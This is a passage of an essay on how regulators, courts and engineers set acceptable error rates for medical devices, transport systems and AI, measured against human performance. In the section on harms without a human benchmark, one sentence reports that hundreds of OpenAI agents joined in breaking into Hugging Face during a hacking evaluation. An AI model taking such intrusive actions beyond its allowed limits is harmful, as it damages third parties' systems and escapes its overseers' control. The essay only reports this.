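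The experts had a human benchmark, because England had audited its own programme in a similar way. They agreed with 55.1% of the negative results that Irish screeners had given. The figure in the English audit was 51%, according to the Irish parliamentary record (Oireachtas, 2019). Both figures are low, but every slide came from a woman who later had cancer, so the reviewers knew there might be something to find, and the audits left out the millions of correct all-clears. The Department of Health's *Minister for Health publishes Report of the Independent Expert Panel Review* records the panel's view that the disagreements were not in themselves a cause for concern.

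That comparison shows that Irish screeners were about as good as English ones, but women still had reason to expect more, because a better test was already available. In March 2020 Ireland began to test samples first for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer, and to examine the cells only if the virus was present. It was reasonable to demand this stricter standard. The old programme's record also did not justify hiding the audit from the women it concerned.

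### What "absolute confidence" meant

Ruth Morrissey had clear smear results in 2009 and 2012 and was diagnosed with cancer in 2014. A review that year found both results wrong, but nobody told her until 2018. In 2019 Mr Justice Kevin Cross of the High Court awarded her and her husband €2.1 million. He held that a competent screener should have "absolute confidence" that a smear is normal before passing it as clear.

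Many doctors took the "absolute confidence" test in the Morrissey judgment to mean that every missed cancer was now negligence. A lawyer for one of the laboratories told the Supreme Court that the legal test would lead to more false positives and repeat screening, according to The Irish Times' *People screening for cancer should not be 'frightened of the courts'*. English newspapers had raised the same alarm in 1999 about a case over missed cancers in Kent, but the English programme continued. Business Post's *The Morrissey judgment and the 'absolute confidence' test* (2019) recalls one headline from that year, "Ruling may destroy screening programme".

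The Supreme Court dismissed the appeals in March 2020, apart from a minor point about damages. Chief Justice Frank Clarke explained that the courts had not created a new standard. The Irish Times' *‘Doomsday predictions’ over court approach to cervical case dismissed* reports that the question was the usual one in professional negligence, whether a reasonably competent screener could have given a clear result. Expert witnesses on both sides had agreed that such a screener does not pass a slide when in doubt. Clarke thought the term "absolute confidence", which described this practice, "may have created more confusion than clarity".

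The rule concerns whether the screener has any doubt while looking at the slide, and it sets no limit on the number of missed cancers. A screener can be certain and wrong, and two competent screeners can disagree about whether a slide leaves any room for doubt. The High Court had itself applied the rule this way, using a competent colleague rather than a perfect one as the baseline. It found the laboratory Medlab negligent for accepting an inadequate sample in 2012, but not for failing to spot suspicious cells on the same slide.

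The Supreme Court of Ireland also held the HSE directly liable because it had taken on responsibility for the screening, even though private laboratories had read the slides. A health service that buys an AI system to read smears could face the same argument.

### What the scandal did to the service

In the spring of 2018 Ireland's health minister offered a free extra smear test to any woman who had already had one through CervicalCheck, the national cervical screening programme. More than 100,000 women accepted, and the laboratories could not keep up with demand.

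| Measure | 2012–17 average | 2018/19 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory results ready within ten working days | 85% | 6% |
| Women with high-grade results seen within four weeks | 93% | 55% |
| All referred women seen within eight weeks | 97% | 59% |
| Referrals a year for symptoms or a doctor's concern | about 5,500 | about 10,600 |
| Women referred for each serious case found | 2.21 | 2.63 |

The health minister told the Oireachtas that some women waited up to 22 weeks for a result. The delays also affected women whose smears suggested serious disease. The extra tests don't seem to have found much more disease. The programme detected 5,853 high-grade cases in the year before the scandal, 5,231 in the year of the offer and 5,010 in the year after, though the number was already falling before 2018.

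Screeners also became more cautious. The share of smears they marked as low-grade abnormal rose from 5.4% in 2017/18 to 7.2% and then 9.4%, above the expected range of 3–8%, while high-grade results stayed at about 1%. Many of the additional low-grade results look like false alarms, because the share of samples with borderline cells that had HPV fell from 34% in 2017/18 to 26% in 2019/20. Screeners had heard in the news about missed cancers but not about false alarms, which could explain the increase. The increase began months before the High Court ruling of May 2019, so the scandal is a more likely cause than the ruling's phrase "absolute confidence".

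Women kept attending screening despite their anger. O'Donovan, Mooney and colleagues interviewed 48 women in 2019 for *Trust and cancer screening* (2021), and all of them raised the scandal without prompting. Many described a serious loss of trust, and some questioned the accuracy of their past tests, but most of those who had always attended planned to continue. Coverage, the share of eligible women tested in the past five years, fell only slightly, from 80.2% in 2017 to 78.7% in 2020.

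Forgetting explains little of this. The programme was only ten years old in 2018, and cervical cancer still killed almost 90 Irish women a year. Coverage was steady or rising among younger women and lowest among those over 50, who were more likely to have known somebody with the disease before screening began. The interviews suggest instead that many women did not understand that a screening test sorts people by risk and cannot rule cancer out, although every results letter warned that no test is 100% effective. They had probably expected almost no errors from the start.

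The predicted collapse did not happen. HSE's *Two years on* (November 2026) reports progress towards eliminating cervical cancer as a public health problem by 2040.

### Pulse oximeters and darker skin

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen from the red and infrared light that passes through, but skin pigment can distort the estimate. Researchers first reported problems in people with darker skin nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. In 2013 the FDA recommended that manufacturers include darker-skinned volunteers in their tests, but a small study could meet the recommendation with only two, too few to reveal a modest bias.

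In December 2020, Michael Sjoding and his colleagues at the University of Michigan published a comparison of hospital patients' oximeter readings with blood tests taken within minutes. When the oximeter showed 92–96%, a range that usually reassures doctors, the blood test showed dangerously low oxygen in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients. During the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors used such readings to help decide who got a hospital bed or a drug.

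An average can hide a difference of this size. If 90 of every 100 readings come from white patients and 10 from Black patients, the overall rate of missed low oxygen is 4.4%, close to the white patients' rate. A hospital that tracked only the overall rate would have little reason to suspect that one group's risk was three times the other's.

The FDA warned in 2021 that pulse oximeters may be less accurate on darker skin, as MedTech Dive notes, and proposed stricter testing in January 2025. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), still a draft in April 2026, recommends testing across the range of skin tones with at least 150 participants, up from a previous minimum of ten.

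Tolerance for the pulse oximeter's errors on dark skin fell because researchers finally counted them. Doctors still knew the device's benefits, and few critics wanted hospitals to stop using it. Before oximeters, a doctor without a blood test had to look for blueness in the lips and skin, which is harder to see on dark skin, so the device has probably protected Black patients too, though less well than white patients. Critics were right to demand a better oximeter, and if anything the demand came thirty years late. During those years the public accepted an error it didn't know about, which would have counted as consent under Chauncey Starr's method of inferring acceptable risk from past accidents.

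### New devices judged by old ones

Most medical devices reach the American market without a trial comparing patients with and without the device. Under the 510(k) procedure, the manufacturer shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. The new device can then serve as the predicate for another.

Small losses can add up along such a chain, as they did in the pharmacy case, where errors rose by 10% with every update. Suppose a program finds 95 of every 100 fractures on X-rays, and a regulator accepts each successor if it finds at most two fewer than its predicate. The tenth successor could then find only 75, far fewer than a doctor who has found 90 throughout.

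Such chains have let bad devices onto the market. Researchers writing in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2013 traced a metal hip implant, the DePuy ASR XL, back through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. DePuy had sold it without a clinical trial and recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation. Some of the earlier devices had gone out of use because they failed too often. A device that the FDA has forced off the market cannot legally serve as a predicate, but one that its maker withdrew voluntarily can.

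IntuitionLabs counts 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices in September 2026, 96.2% of which went through the 510(k) route. The share for medical devices in general is roughly four in five, according to figures in *FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (2026), which questions how an AI product can be equivalent to the devices that came before it.

*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) examined devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021 and found that more than a third descended from devices without any AI. In radiology, the program's task often changed along the chain of predicates, the earlier devices to which new ones are compared for clearance. A program that measures a tumour a doctor has already found might thus become the predicate for one that looks for tumours, though a mistake by the second could do far more harm.

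This evidence shows that the baseline can drift, but not that AI devices have become worse. A newer device may well be better than its predicate, and the FDA can ask for test results before clearing it. Outsiders, however, can rarely check whether it is better. RAPS (2025), the publication of a society for regulatory professionals, reports on a review of 903 AI devices, for which basic measures of accuracy were typically unavailable. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices (4.8%), on average 1.2 years after clearance. Of 98 cleared programs that help doctors read scans, only two had been tested in a study that followed new patients.

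A fixed baseline would stop the drift. If every fracture-detection program had to find at least as many fractures as radiologists do on the same set of X-rays, the tenth program would have to meet the same standard as the first. In 2018 the FDA proposed encouraging manufacturers to choose predicates, the existing devices they compare new ones with, that are less than ten years old. This would discourage comparisons with obsolete devices but still allow each new device to be slightly worse than its predicate.

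### AI in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial, which provides some of the best evidence on a medical AI system, used current human practice as its baseline. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other, an AI program scored each mammogram for risk, and one radiologist read it if the score was low and two if it was high. The program also marked suspicious spots, according to Lund University. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings.

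Radiologists using AI found 338 cancers at screening, and those without it found 262. The false-alarm rate was the same, with 98.5% of healthy women in both groups correctly given the all-clear (epocrates). The final results, published in January 2026, added interval cancers, which appear after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it (HealthDay, 2026).

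Those rates amount to 82 women and 93 women. ecancer presents the difference as a 12% reduction, but with so few cases the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial doesn't show that AI prevents interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance that an increase of less than 20% would count as no worse, so the trial does show that one radiologist with AI can usually replace two without adding many missed cancers. This is a large gain where radiologists are scarce.

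The benefit of finding the 76 extra cancers at screening is also hard to judge. If each had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen by far more than 11. Some would otherwise have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may help. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case her treatment was unnecessary. Only longer follow-up can distinguish these two groups. The trial was also too short to measure whether radiologists lose skill when they work with AI.

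The trial had a control group, so the evidence for the method's benefit doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But a clinic that adopts the method will still have women with interval cancers, and their lawyers will find the program's score in the records.

### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who overrules AI

Grayson Baird, Michael Bernstein and their colleagues tested how such a score might affect a trial. They described two invented lawsuits to more than 1,300 members of the public, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. Some participants heard nothing about AI, while others learned that an AI system had either missed the problem too or found it.

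In every version of the brain case, the radiologist missed the bleed. With no AI, 56% sided with the patient, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and 73% when the AI had spotted it. An AI that agreed with the radiologist gave little protection, since the drop from 56% to 50% could be chance, but an AI that disagreed made people much more likely to side with the patient.

When the researchers also told participants how often the AI's alarms were false, the share siding with the patient fell from 73% to 49%. In the chest case, the same information made little difference. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that, in general, telling participants the error rates softened their judgement.

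Jurors are right to take the error rate into account. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans for bleeding, and 10 of them show it. A radiologist who dismisses 91 of the flags, including one of the real ones, is right 90 times and wrong once. The jury hears about the one patient, and unless it also learns about the other 90, the radiologist seems to have ignored a clear warning. If nine in ten flags had been correct, dismissing one without a good reason would look careless even to a jury that knew the full figures.

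Fear of such verdicts could lead radiologists to follow the AI's alarms against their own judgement. Patients would then have more needless scans and biopsies, much as Irish women had more needless referrals after 2018.

In a follow-up experiment, nearly 300 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes two versions of the case. In one, the radiologist read the scan only after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read the scan alone first, then again with the AI's result. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that jurors sided with the patient less often after the double reading, although the injury was the same.

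These cases were invented, and most real malpractice claims never reach a jury, but hospitals' lawyers may still notice the result. The Swedish clinics mainly saved time. If hospitals have every scan read twice to protect themselves in court, they could lose much of that saving without knowing whether the second reading helps patients.

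## How laws and engineering rules set the comparison

Laws and engineering standards are better evidence than polls of how much error institutions accept. Regulators have to put their limits in writing, and a manufacturer that misses one may not be able to sell its product, whereas poll respondents and mock jurors make up a limit on the spot. A number in a regulation can also stay the same after everyone who remembers where it came from has retired.

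Under EU railway law, engineers don't have to further reduce the risk of a technical failure that could cause a catastrophe if it happens at most once in a billion operating hours. Aviation uses the same figure. But van Veen (2014), in *Is it safe enough?*, warns that a railway can meet its legal duties and still face outrage after an accident, because the public expects "absolute safety and zero error".

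### Three railway rules

French engineers follow a rule called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good". It requires a new transport system to offer a level of risk at least as good as that of any equivalent existing system, according to Haugen and Rausand's *Risk acceptance criteria*. "Globally" means that engineers compare total risk, so a new metro may have slightly more door injuries if it has fewer derailments.

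The rule becomes stricter whenever a new generation of trains is safer than required. Suppose existing trains have 100 serious accidents per billion kilometres, and manufacturers aim 20% below the limit to be sure of passing. The next trains have 80, which becomes the new limit, and the ones after that have 64. After five generations the limit is 33, and a copy of the original train would have about three times as many accidents as allowed. If no manufacturer improves anything, the limit stays at 100, but it never rises. American medical devices, by contrast, can get slightly worse with each "substantially equivalent" successor.

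French law now uses the words "at least equivalent", and engineers must also account for advances in good practice since the older system was built. *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from STRMTG, the state's safety office for trams, metros and ski lifts, explains how to apply this. According to the guide, a purely numerical proof is unsuitable for a whole transport system, so designers mostly show that they have followed current standards or copied solutions with a good record.

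Designers are not allowed to count the lives that a new line saves by drawing people off the roads. Suppose cars kill 5 people for every 100 million passenger-kilometres and existing trams kill 1, but a town can afford only a cheaper tram that would kill 1.5. For every 100 million passenger-kilometres it took from cars, the cheaper tram would save 3.5 lives, but it would fail the test. STRMTG argues that counting such savings would inevitably lower the safety of future systems. That is a good reason if the town could have bought the better tram, which would have saved 4 lives, but not if the alternative is no tram at all.

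STRMTG also forbids designers to offset a higher risk of derailments, collisions or fires by reducing accidents that hurt one person at a time. It cites the severity of derailments, collisions and fires, and their potential impact in the media. French engineers therefore have to allow for the public's stronger reaction to several deaths at once.

The German rule, minimum endogenous mortality, is based on the yearly risk of dying from technological causes, such as transport, machines, work and sport. This risk is lowest among children aged 5 to 15, for whom the rule uses a figure of 2 deaths per 10,000 a year. A new transport system may add at most 1 in 100,000 to a person's yearly risk of death, one-twentieth of the children's rate. For a metro with a million regular passengers, the limit is 10 deaths a year.

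This limit should fall as childhood becomes safer, but it will only do so if somebody updates the figure. In Germany today, fewer than 1 in 10,000 children of that age die each year from any cause. A twentieth of that is 1 in 200,000, so an updated limit would be at most half the current one.

British railways must keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The principle comes from a 1949 judgment about a miner, Mr Edwards, who died when an unsupported underground road collapsed. *Railway industry guidance on managing risks* (Jack, 2017) quotes the test, which requires an employer to reduce a risk unless there is a "gross disproportion" between the risk and the cost, time or trouble of averting it.

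Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, later gave the principle numerical limits. It tolerates a yearly risk of death of at most 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, according to *Risk Acceptance Criteria in the Landbased Process Industry* (Lundteigen, 2009). Vaillant (2015) quotes the regulator's reasoning that a risk of 1 in 1,000 is not totally unacceptable if the worker knows about it and gets a matching benefit. Below about 1 in a million, the regulator considers it unreasonable to ask for improvements that cost money.

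Between those levels, engineers compare costs with benefits. Hansard (2002), the record of the British parliament, reports that the regulator valued preventing one railway death at £2.65 million when it assessed a train warning system. Suppose a device would prevent two deaths over its lifetime, a benefit of £5.3 million. If engineers consider a cost grossly disproportionate when it exceeds three times the benefit, the railway must install the device at any price up to £15.9 million. If the price falls from £20 million to £15 million, installing it becomes compulsory, even though the danger is the same and nobody has forgotten past conditions. This tightening is warranted because a safer alternative has become affordable.

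Fixed limits give companies less reason to improve. Ersdal, in slides for Norway's petroleum safety regulator, points out that weak limits are the right business choice, and in Norway the plant's owner sets them. Ersdal sees ALARP (reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable") as the alternative but finds it hard to make work unless regulators also control how companies apply it.

### The human driver as the standard

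In June 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published twenty rules for automated driving. Under these rules, authorities should license a system only if it promises to do less harm than human drivers, which the commission called a positive balance of risks. The commission also wanted manufacturers to keep reducing harm, with the long-term aim of preventing it completely.

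A positive balance can still leave some people worse off. Suppose that over a given distance human drivers seriously injure two passengers and four people outside the car, while an automated fleet injures no passengers but five people outside. The total falls from six to five, but people outside the car are in more danger. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) therefore recommends checking how risk is distributed, and it mentions stricter standards such as comparing the fleet only with unimpaired drivers. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that EU and United Nations rules also use human driving as their baseline, but leave it unclear how regulators should handle concerns that accident totals don't capture.

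Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 compares automated vehicles with "careful and competent" human drivers. It requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for at least that level of safety and for safer roads than there would be without automated vehicles. This standard can be much stricter than a comparison with the average driver. In the invented group of five drivers, leaving out the careless driver, who had 20 crashes, cuts the average from 6 to 2.5. A car with 4 crashes would have a positive balance of risks compared with the whole group but would fail the British test.

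The standard is hard to apply because nobody counts crashes separately for careful and competent drivers. From June to September 2025, the government asked for evidence on how to interpret the standard and measure vehicles against it. A second call for evidence, on the wider rules for approving and operating the vehicles, ran until March 2026. The government planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

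STRMTG's *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025), a non-binding French government guide to automated road transport, sets a numerical benchmark by multiplying accident rates from 2015 to 2019 by 0.2. The table shows the resulting average distance between fatal accidents.

| Type of traffic | Human drivers | Target for automated systems |
|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 529 million km | 2.6 billion km |
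| National roads | 126 million km | 631 million km |
| Other roads | 158 million km | 792 million km |
| Urban public transport | 35 million km | 176 million km |

The guide corrects for injuries that the police never recorded, which makes the target for non-fatal accidents easier to meet. On most roads it multiplies the recorded rate of those accidents by 3.4 before applying the factor of 0.2. Without this correction, an operator who reported every minor injury would be compared with drivers who reported less than a third of their injury accidents.

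A French rule called "at least equivalent" requires an automated shuttle to be five times as safe as the average human driver. Officials chose that factor when nearly every vehicle in France still had a human driver, so the strictness can't be the result of people forgetting what human driving was like. Part of it is fair, since the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. The rest comes from the EU's goal of sharply reducing road deaths, which human drivers haven't met either. The guide doesn't separate the two parts, so nobody can tell how much stricter the French rule is than the British test.

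The factor of 0.2 is close to what the Americans in Shariff and colleagues' surveys demanded of self-driving cars.

### When few people drive

A safety benchmark based on human drivers becomes less reliable as people drive fewer miles. About 1,600 people a year die on Britain's roads, over roughly 330 billion vehicle miles. If people drove only 1% of those miles at the same death rate, there would be about 16 deaths a year, and chance alone could move the figure between about 8 and 24. A robotaxi company could therefore pass a comparison with human drivers one year and fail it the next without any change in its cars.

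The remaining human drivers would also be unusual. They might be enthusiasts who drive well, or people in remote areas who drive old cars on bad roads. They would share the road with machines that brake for their mistakes, which would make them look safer than drivers in 2026. If they rarely drove, they might lose skill, and a benchmark based on them would become easier to meet.

Regulators could freeze the benchmark while the data are still good, as the French guide does with its accident rates from 2015 to 2019. That would preserve a record of what human drivers did, so that people don't forget it. But a frozen rate would eventually be too easy to meet, like the 400 errors a year in the invented pharmacy case after the rival's checker arrives.

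France's second method doesn't depend on human drivers, because designers can compare a new system with an existing one. STRMTG's *Guide d’application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025) normally requires the existing system to be automated too, with at least two years of good service. Designers can thus compare the first automated shuttles with human drivers, and later shuttles with those first ones. As with the trains in the earlier example, the limit would fall with each better generation.

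The British test is vaguer and may last longer. Courts already judge careless driving by what they would expect of a competent and careful driver, who is an imagined person rather than a statistical average, so judges can keep using that standard when nobody drives. But they might begin to imagine a driver who never gets tired and sees in the dark, because every vehicle around them behaves that way.

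### Judging people by the machine's standard

Negligence law could reverse the comparison and hold people to the standard of machines. The starting point is *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), an American case about two tugs that were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed the forecasts that had sent other tugs to shelter. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, and the owner argued that it had followed custom. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable anyway, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

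The law professor Ryan Abbott extends this reasoning in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018). He argues that once a machine is safer than a reasonable person at some task and is practical to use, courts should judge people by what the machine would have done. A pharmacist who missed a dangerous drug combination would then be negligent if the checker would have caught it, however careful the pharmacist had been.

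In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau expect malpractice law to push medicine the same way, and they worry about the result. A hospital that risks a lawsuit whenever it doesn't use a machine that outperforms doctors will use the machine, and may then employ fewer doctors to save money. Later machines would have fewer human diagnoses to learn from, and fewer people would be able to notice a machine's mistakes. The three propose changing the law so that doctors keep a meaningful part in diagnosis.

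One reply is that the tugboat case was about equipment. The judge blamed the owner for sending out tugs without radios and did not expect the captains to sense a gale 200 miles away. By the same logic, a pharmacy might be negligent if it didn't buy the checker, but a pharmacist working by hand during a breakdown would only have to do what a competent pharmacist can do without it. This seems the better reading of the case, and it puts the pressure on the people who control the budget.

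American courts have usually let doctors' own customs set the standard of care. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a Washington State court found eye doctors negligent for not giving a young patient a simple glaucoma test that the profession didn't routinely give at that age, but the case is famous because it was an exception. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen concluded in 2019 that the law encouraged doctors to stick to usual care and use AI mainly to confirm their decisions. If custom sets the standard, courts would hold doctors to an AI's level of performance only after most doctors had adopted the AI.

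A patient must also show that the machine would have prevented the particular injury. In the pharmacy case, even if all of the checker's 100 errors are among the pharmacists' 400, it would have caught the other 300. The chance that it would have caught a given pharmacist's error is therefore at least 75%, which is enough for a court that applies the more-likely-than-not standard. If the checker made 250 errors, it might have caught only 150 of the 400, and the patient's lawyer would have to run the actual prescription through the checker to find out whether it would have caught the mistake.

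Jurors may become less tolerant of human error before the law changes. If real jurors react as the mock jurors did to the missed brain bleed, this will happen wherever a machine's result is available for comparison. The stricter standard is warranted if the machine is better overall and the evidence includes its false alarms.

### Whether the human bar is too low

Robotaxis may already meet a strict human benchmark in some cities. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Their injury crash rate was therefore about a fifth of the human rate, close to the French factor of 0.2, although the French rates come from other roads and a different way of counting accidents. The reduction in crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, where differences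 in what the police record may have affected the comparison.

In July 2026, Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* accepted these findings but called "safer than humans" an unlivable standard. The study counted collisions, so it left out robotaxis that block ambulances, park in bike lanes or pass stopped school buses. The cars also add to traffic and drive empty for longer than Uber and Lyft cars do. The article argues for public transport instead, citing an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders.

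If the 81% reduction in injury crashes also applied to deaths, robotaxi passengers would die at about a fifth of the drivers' rate, or twice the rate of transit riders. Over a distance in which 10 drivers would die, 2 robotaxi passengers or 1 transit rider would die. Moving that much travel from private cars to robotaxis would save 8 lives, while moving it from buses and trains would add 1 death. Robotaxis would therefore reduce deaths among travellers unless nearly nine in ten of their passengers came from public transport. If a city could persuade drivers to take the bus instead, it would save 9 lives over the same distance.

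Streetsblog's argument is a strong case for funding buses but a much weaker one for keeping robotaxis off the road. Excluding robotaxis doesn't create a bus route, and most people who would have used them may go back to cars with human drivers. The usual reply to demands for a higher bar is similar: refusing a safer system means more deaths now. French urban buses have about 20 fatal accidents in 700 million kilometres. An automated shuttle that was twice as safe would have about 10, but the French target is 4. If officials rejected the shuttle for missing the target, there would be about 10 more fatal accidents over that distance. Models of the harm from delay apply the same reasoning to whole countries.

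The German commission's rules let officials admit the shuttle at 10 and require the next one to do better, which the reply assumes they cannot do. The best argument for a higher bar at the start is political. Regulators can control a company with a few test vehicles much more easily than one with 100,000 vehicles and millions of customers. Officials who doubt they could tighten the rules later have a reason to ask for more at the beginning, though they should count the accidents that the delay will cause.

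### Harms without a human benchmark

Some AI systems do things that no group of people does. According to the evaluator METR, about 700 of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) joined in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills in July 2026. Nobody has measured how often people taking such a test do the same. A regulator could instead compare running the agents with not running them, in which case any intrusion counts against them.

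The railway rules differ in how easily regulators could apply them to an entirely new kind of AI. GAMAB needs an existing system to compare with, and French law requires a special safety study when none exists. Regulators could apply the other two rules, because minimum endogenous mortality needs only the background risk of death and ALARP needs only the cost of further precautions. But the endogenous mortality limit of 1 in 100,000 a year would permit 500 deaths annually in a country of 50 million, and it doesn't distinguish 500 separate deaths from one disaster. Britain's safety regulator has a separate limit for disasters, and regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

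In other uses, there are human decisions to compare with but no agreed right answers. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, discuss AI that evaluates bids for government contracts. Developers often argue that such systems are "no worse than baseline", although nobody has formally tested the human baseline. If two officials disagree about 20 bids in 100, and the AI disagrees with each of them about 20, then the AI agrees with the officials as often as they agree with each other, but all three may still favour the wrong companies.

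Levy and Perl, who propose aviation-style failure limits for AI, find that the EU's AI Act, the main American framework and the Council of Europe's AI treaty all require some control of risk without setting a numerical limit. Under their proposal, testers would estimate a system's failure rate from its answers, without access to its internal workings. This could take a lot of testing. If a prescription checker fails on 1 in 1,000 prescriptions, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 random ones is about 5%, so seeing none is good evidence that the checker meets a limit of 1 in 1,000. Similar evidence for a limit of one in a billion would require testing three billion prescriptions without a failure.

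Levy and Perl's method needs fewer tests because it uses how close the system came to each mistake, but it relies on those near misses following a regular statistical pattern. It also covers only a system's own random failures, not attacks by outsiders. A certificate might therefore be sound for a pharmacy checker but of little use for agents that other people are trying to misuse.

Levy and Perl treat choosing a number as a value judgement, separate from the technical work of testing. This is a reason to involve the public, as Britain did with its numbers for tolerable risk. After a long public inquiry into a nuclear power station at Sizewell, the inquiry's inspector, Frank Layfield, recommended in 1987 that the Health and Safety Executive publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. The Executive did so in 1988, invited comments and issued a revised version in 1992.

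For AI, some researchers have tried citizens' juries, in which a small group of ordinary people hears from experts and deliberates for several days. In 2019, two juries in England discussed how much accuracy they would give up to get AI decisions that could be explained. For medical uses, they mostly preferred accuracy. They did not choose a failure rate, but a jury could if it heard how often people fail at the task, how often the machine does, and what would replace the machine if it missed the limit. If a jury in the pharmacy case didn't know what the replacement would be, it might choose a limit of 50 errors a year and bring back the 400.

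## Measuring harm that did not happen

Crashes that robotaxis prevent leave no records to count, so researchers estimate them. They multiply the rate at which human drivers crash per mile by the miles the robotaxis drove, then subtract the crashes the robotaxis had. The difference is the counterfactual benefit. It depends heavily on which human drivers and which crashes the researchers include in the comparison.

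### Fifty million miles without a driver

The main independent estimate comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) starts with the crash reports that companies running automated vehicles sent to the federal road safety regulator between July 2021 and December 2024. These reports include incidents much smaller than those people report to the police, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot.

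Teoh and colleagues first removed duplicates, which cut 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They dropped about a quarter of those because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving it, or no real crash had happened. That left 736 incidents with a usable description. For each one, the three researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the car. They always counted a crash that set off an airbag, but usually not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. They answered yes for 80 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577. They then counted every "maybe" as a "yes", which makes the robotaxis' record look worse.

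Of those 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel. These cars had driven about 50 million miles, so they crashed 1.28 times per million miles. Human drivers in the same four urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. At that rate, people would have had about 203 crashes over Waymo's miles, so about 139 crashes did not happen. Allowing for chance in Waymo's small numbers, that estimate could range from about 122 to 152.

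The cities differ a great deal. The table multiplies the human crash rate in each city by Waymo's miles there.

| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Human crashes per million miles | Crashes expected from humans | Waymo's crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 4.63 | 131 | 31 | 100 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 2.40 | 38 | 25 | 13 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 4.01 | 21 | 6 | 15 |
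| Austin | 0.6 million | 3.48 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 50.0 million | | 192 | 64 | 128 |

The total is 128 instead of 139 because Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in San Francisco, where the human rate is low, than people did. Matching the years as well as the cities gives 142, mainly because the recorded human mileage in Phoenix fell by nearly a fifth in 2024. Teoh and colleagues think this drop may be an error in the data.

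Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, although its own rates in the two cities were fairly similar, at 1.10 and 1.56. Most of the contrast comes from the human drivers, whose recorded crash rate was almost twice as high in Phoenix as in San Francisco. Reporting rules may explain part of that gap, since Arizona asked for a police report once damage reached $300 and California only at $1,000.

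The San Francisco figure also covers Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. If people crash more often in the dense city than in the suburbs, the comparison is unfair to Waymo. The researchers excluded freeways for both Waymo and human drivers, but they couldn't match the time of day because nobody publishes mileage by the hour. About 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes.

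### Which crashes to count

Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, a sceptical article for the car website Jalopnik, complains that crash data for automated vehicles are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. The IIHS study's result depends heavily on this sorting. Of the 372 incidents with driverless Waymos, only 25 were a clear "yes". Counting only those 25 puts Waymo's crash rate 88% below the human rate. Counting all 372 puts it at 1.8 times the human rate, but that compares every Waymo incident, however minor, with only the human crashes reported to police.

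Counting only crashes that involved the police requires less judgement. According to the reports, the police were involved in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybes" and 16% of the rest. If those shares hold for driverless Waymos, the police were involved in about 83 of the 372 incidents, which would put Waymo's rate 59% below the human one. Waymo's own researchers used a similar rule in 2024 and found a 55% reduction. The estimate of a 68% reduction may therefore be somewhat generous, but Waymo still has an advantage under any reasonable way of counting.

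The Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, titled a 2026 podcast episode *Waymo is 5.5 times worse than a human driver*. The Institute's crash data cannot produce such a ratio even if every scrape is counted, and Waymo has driven too few miles to calculate a reliable ratio for deaths.

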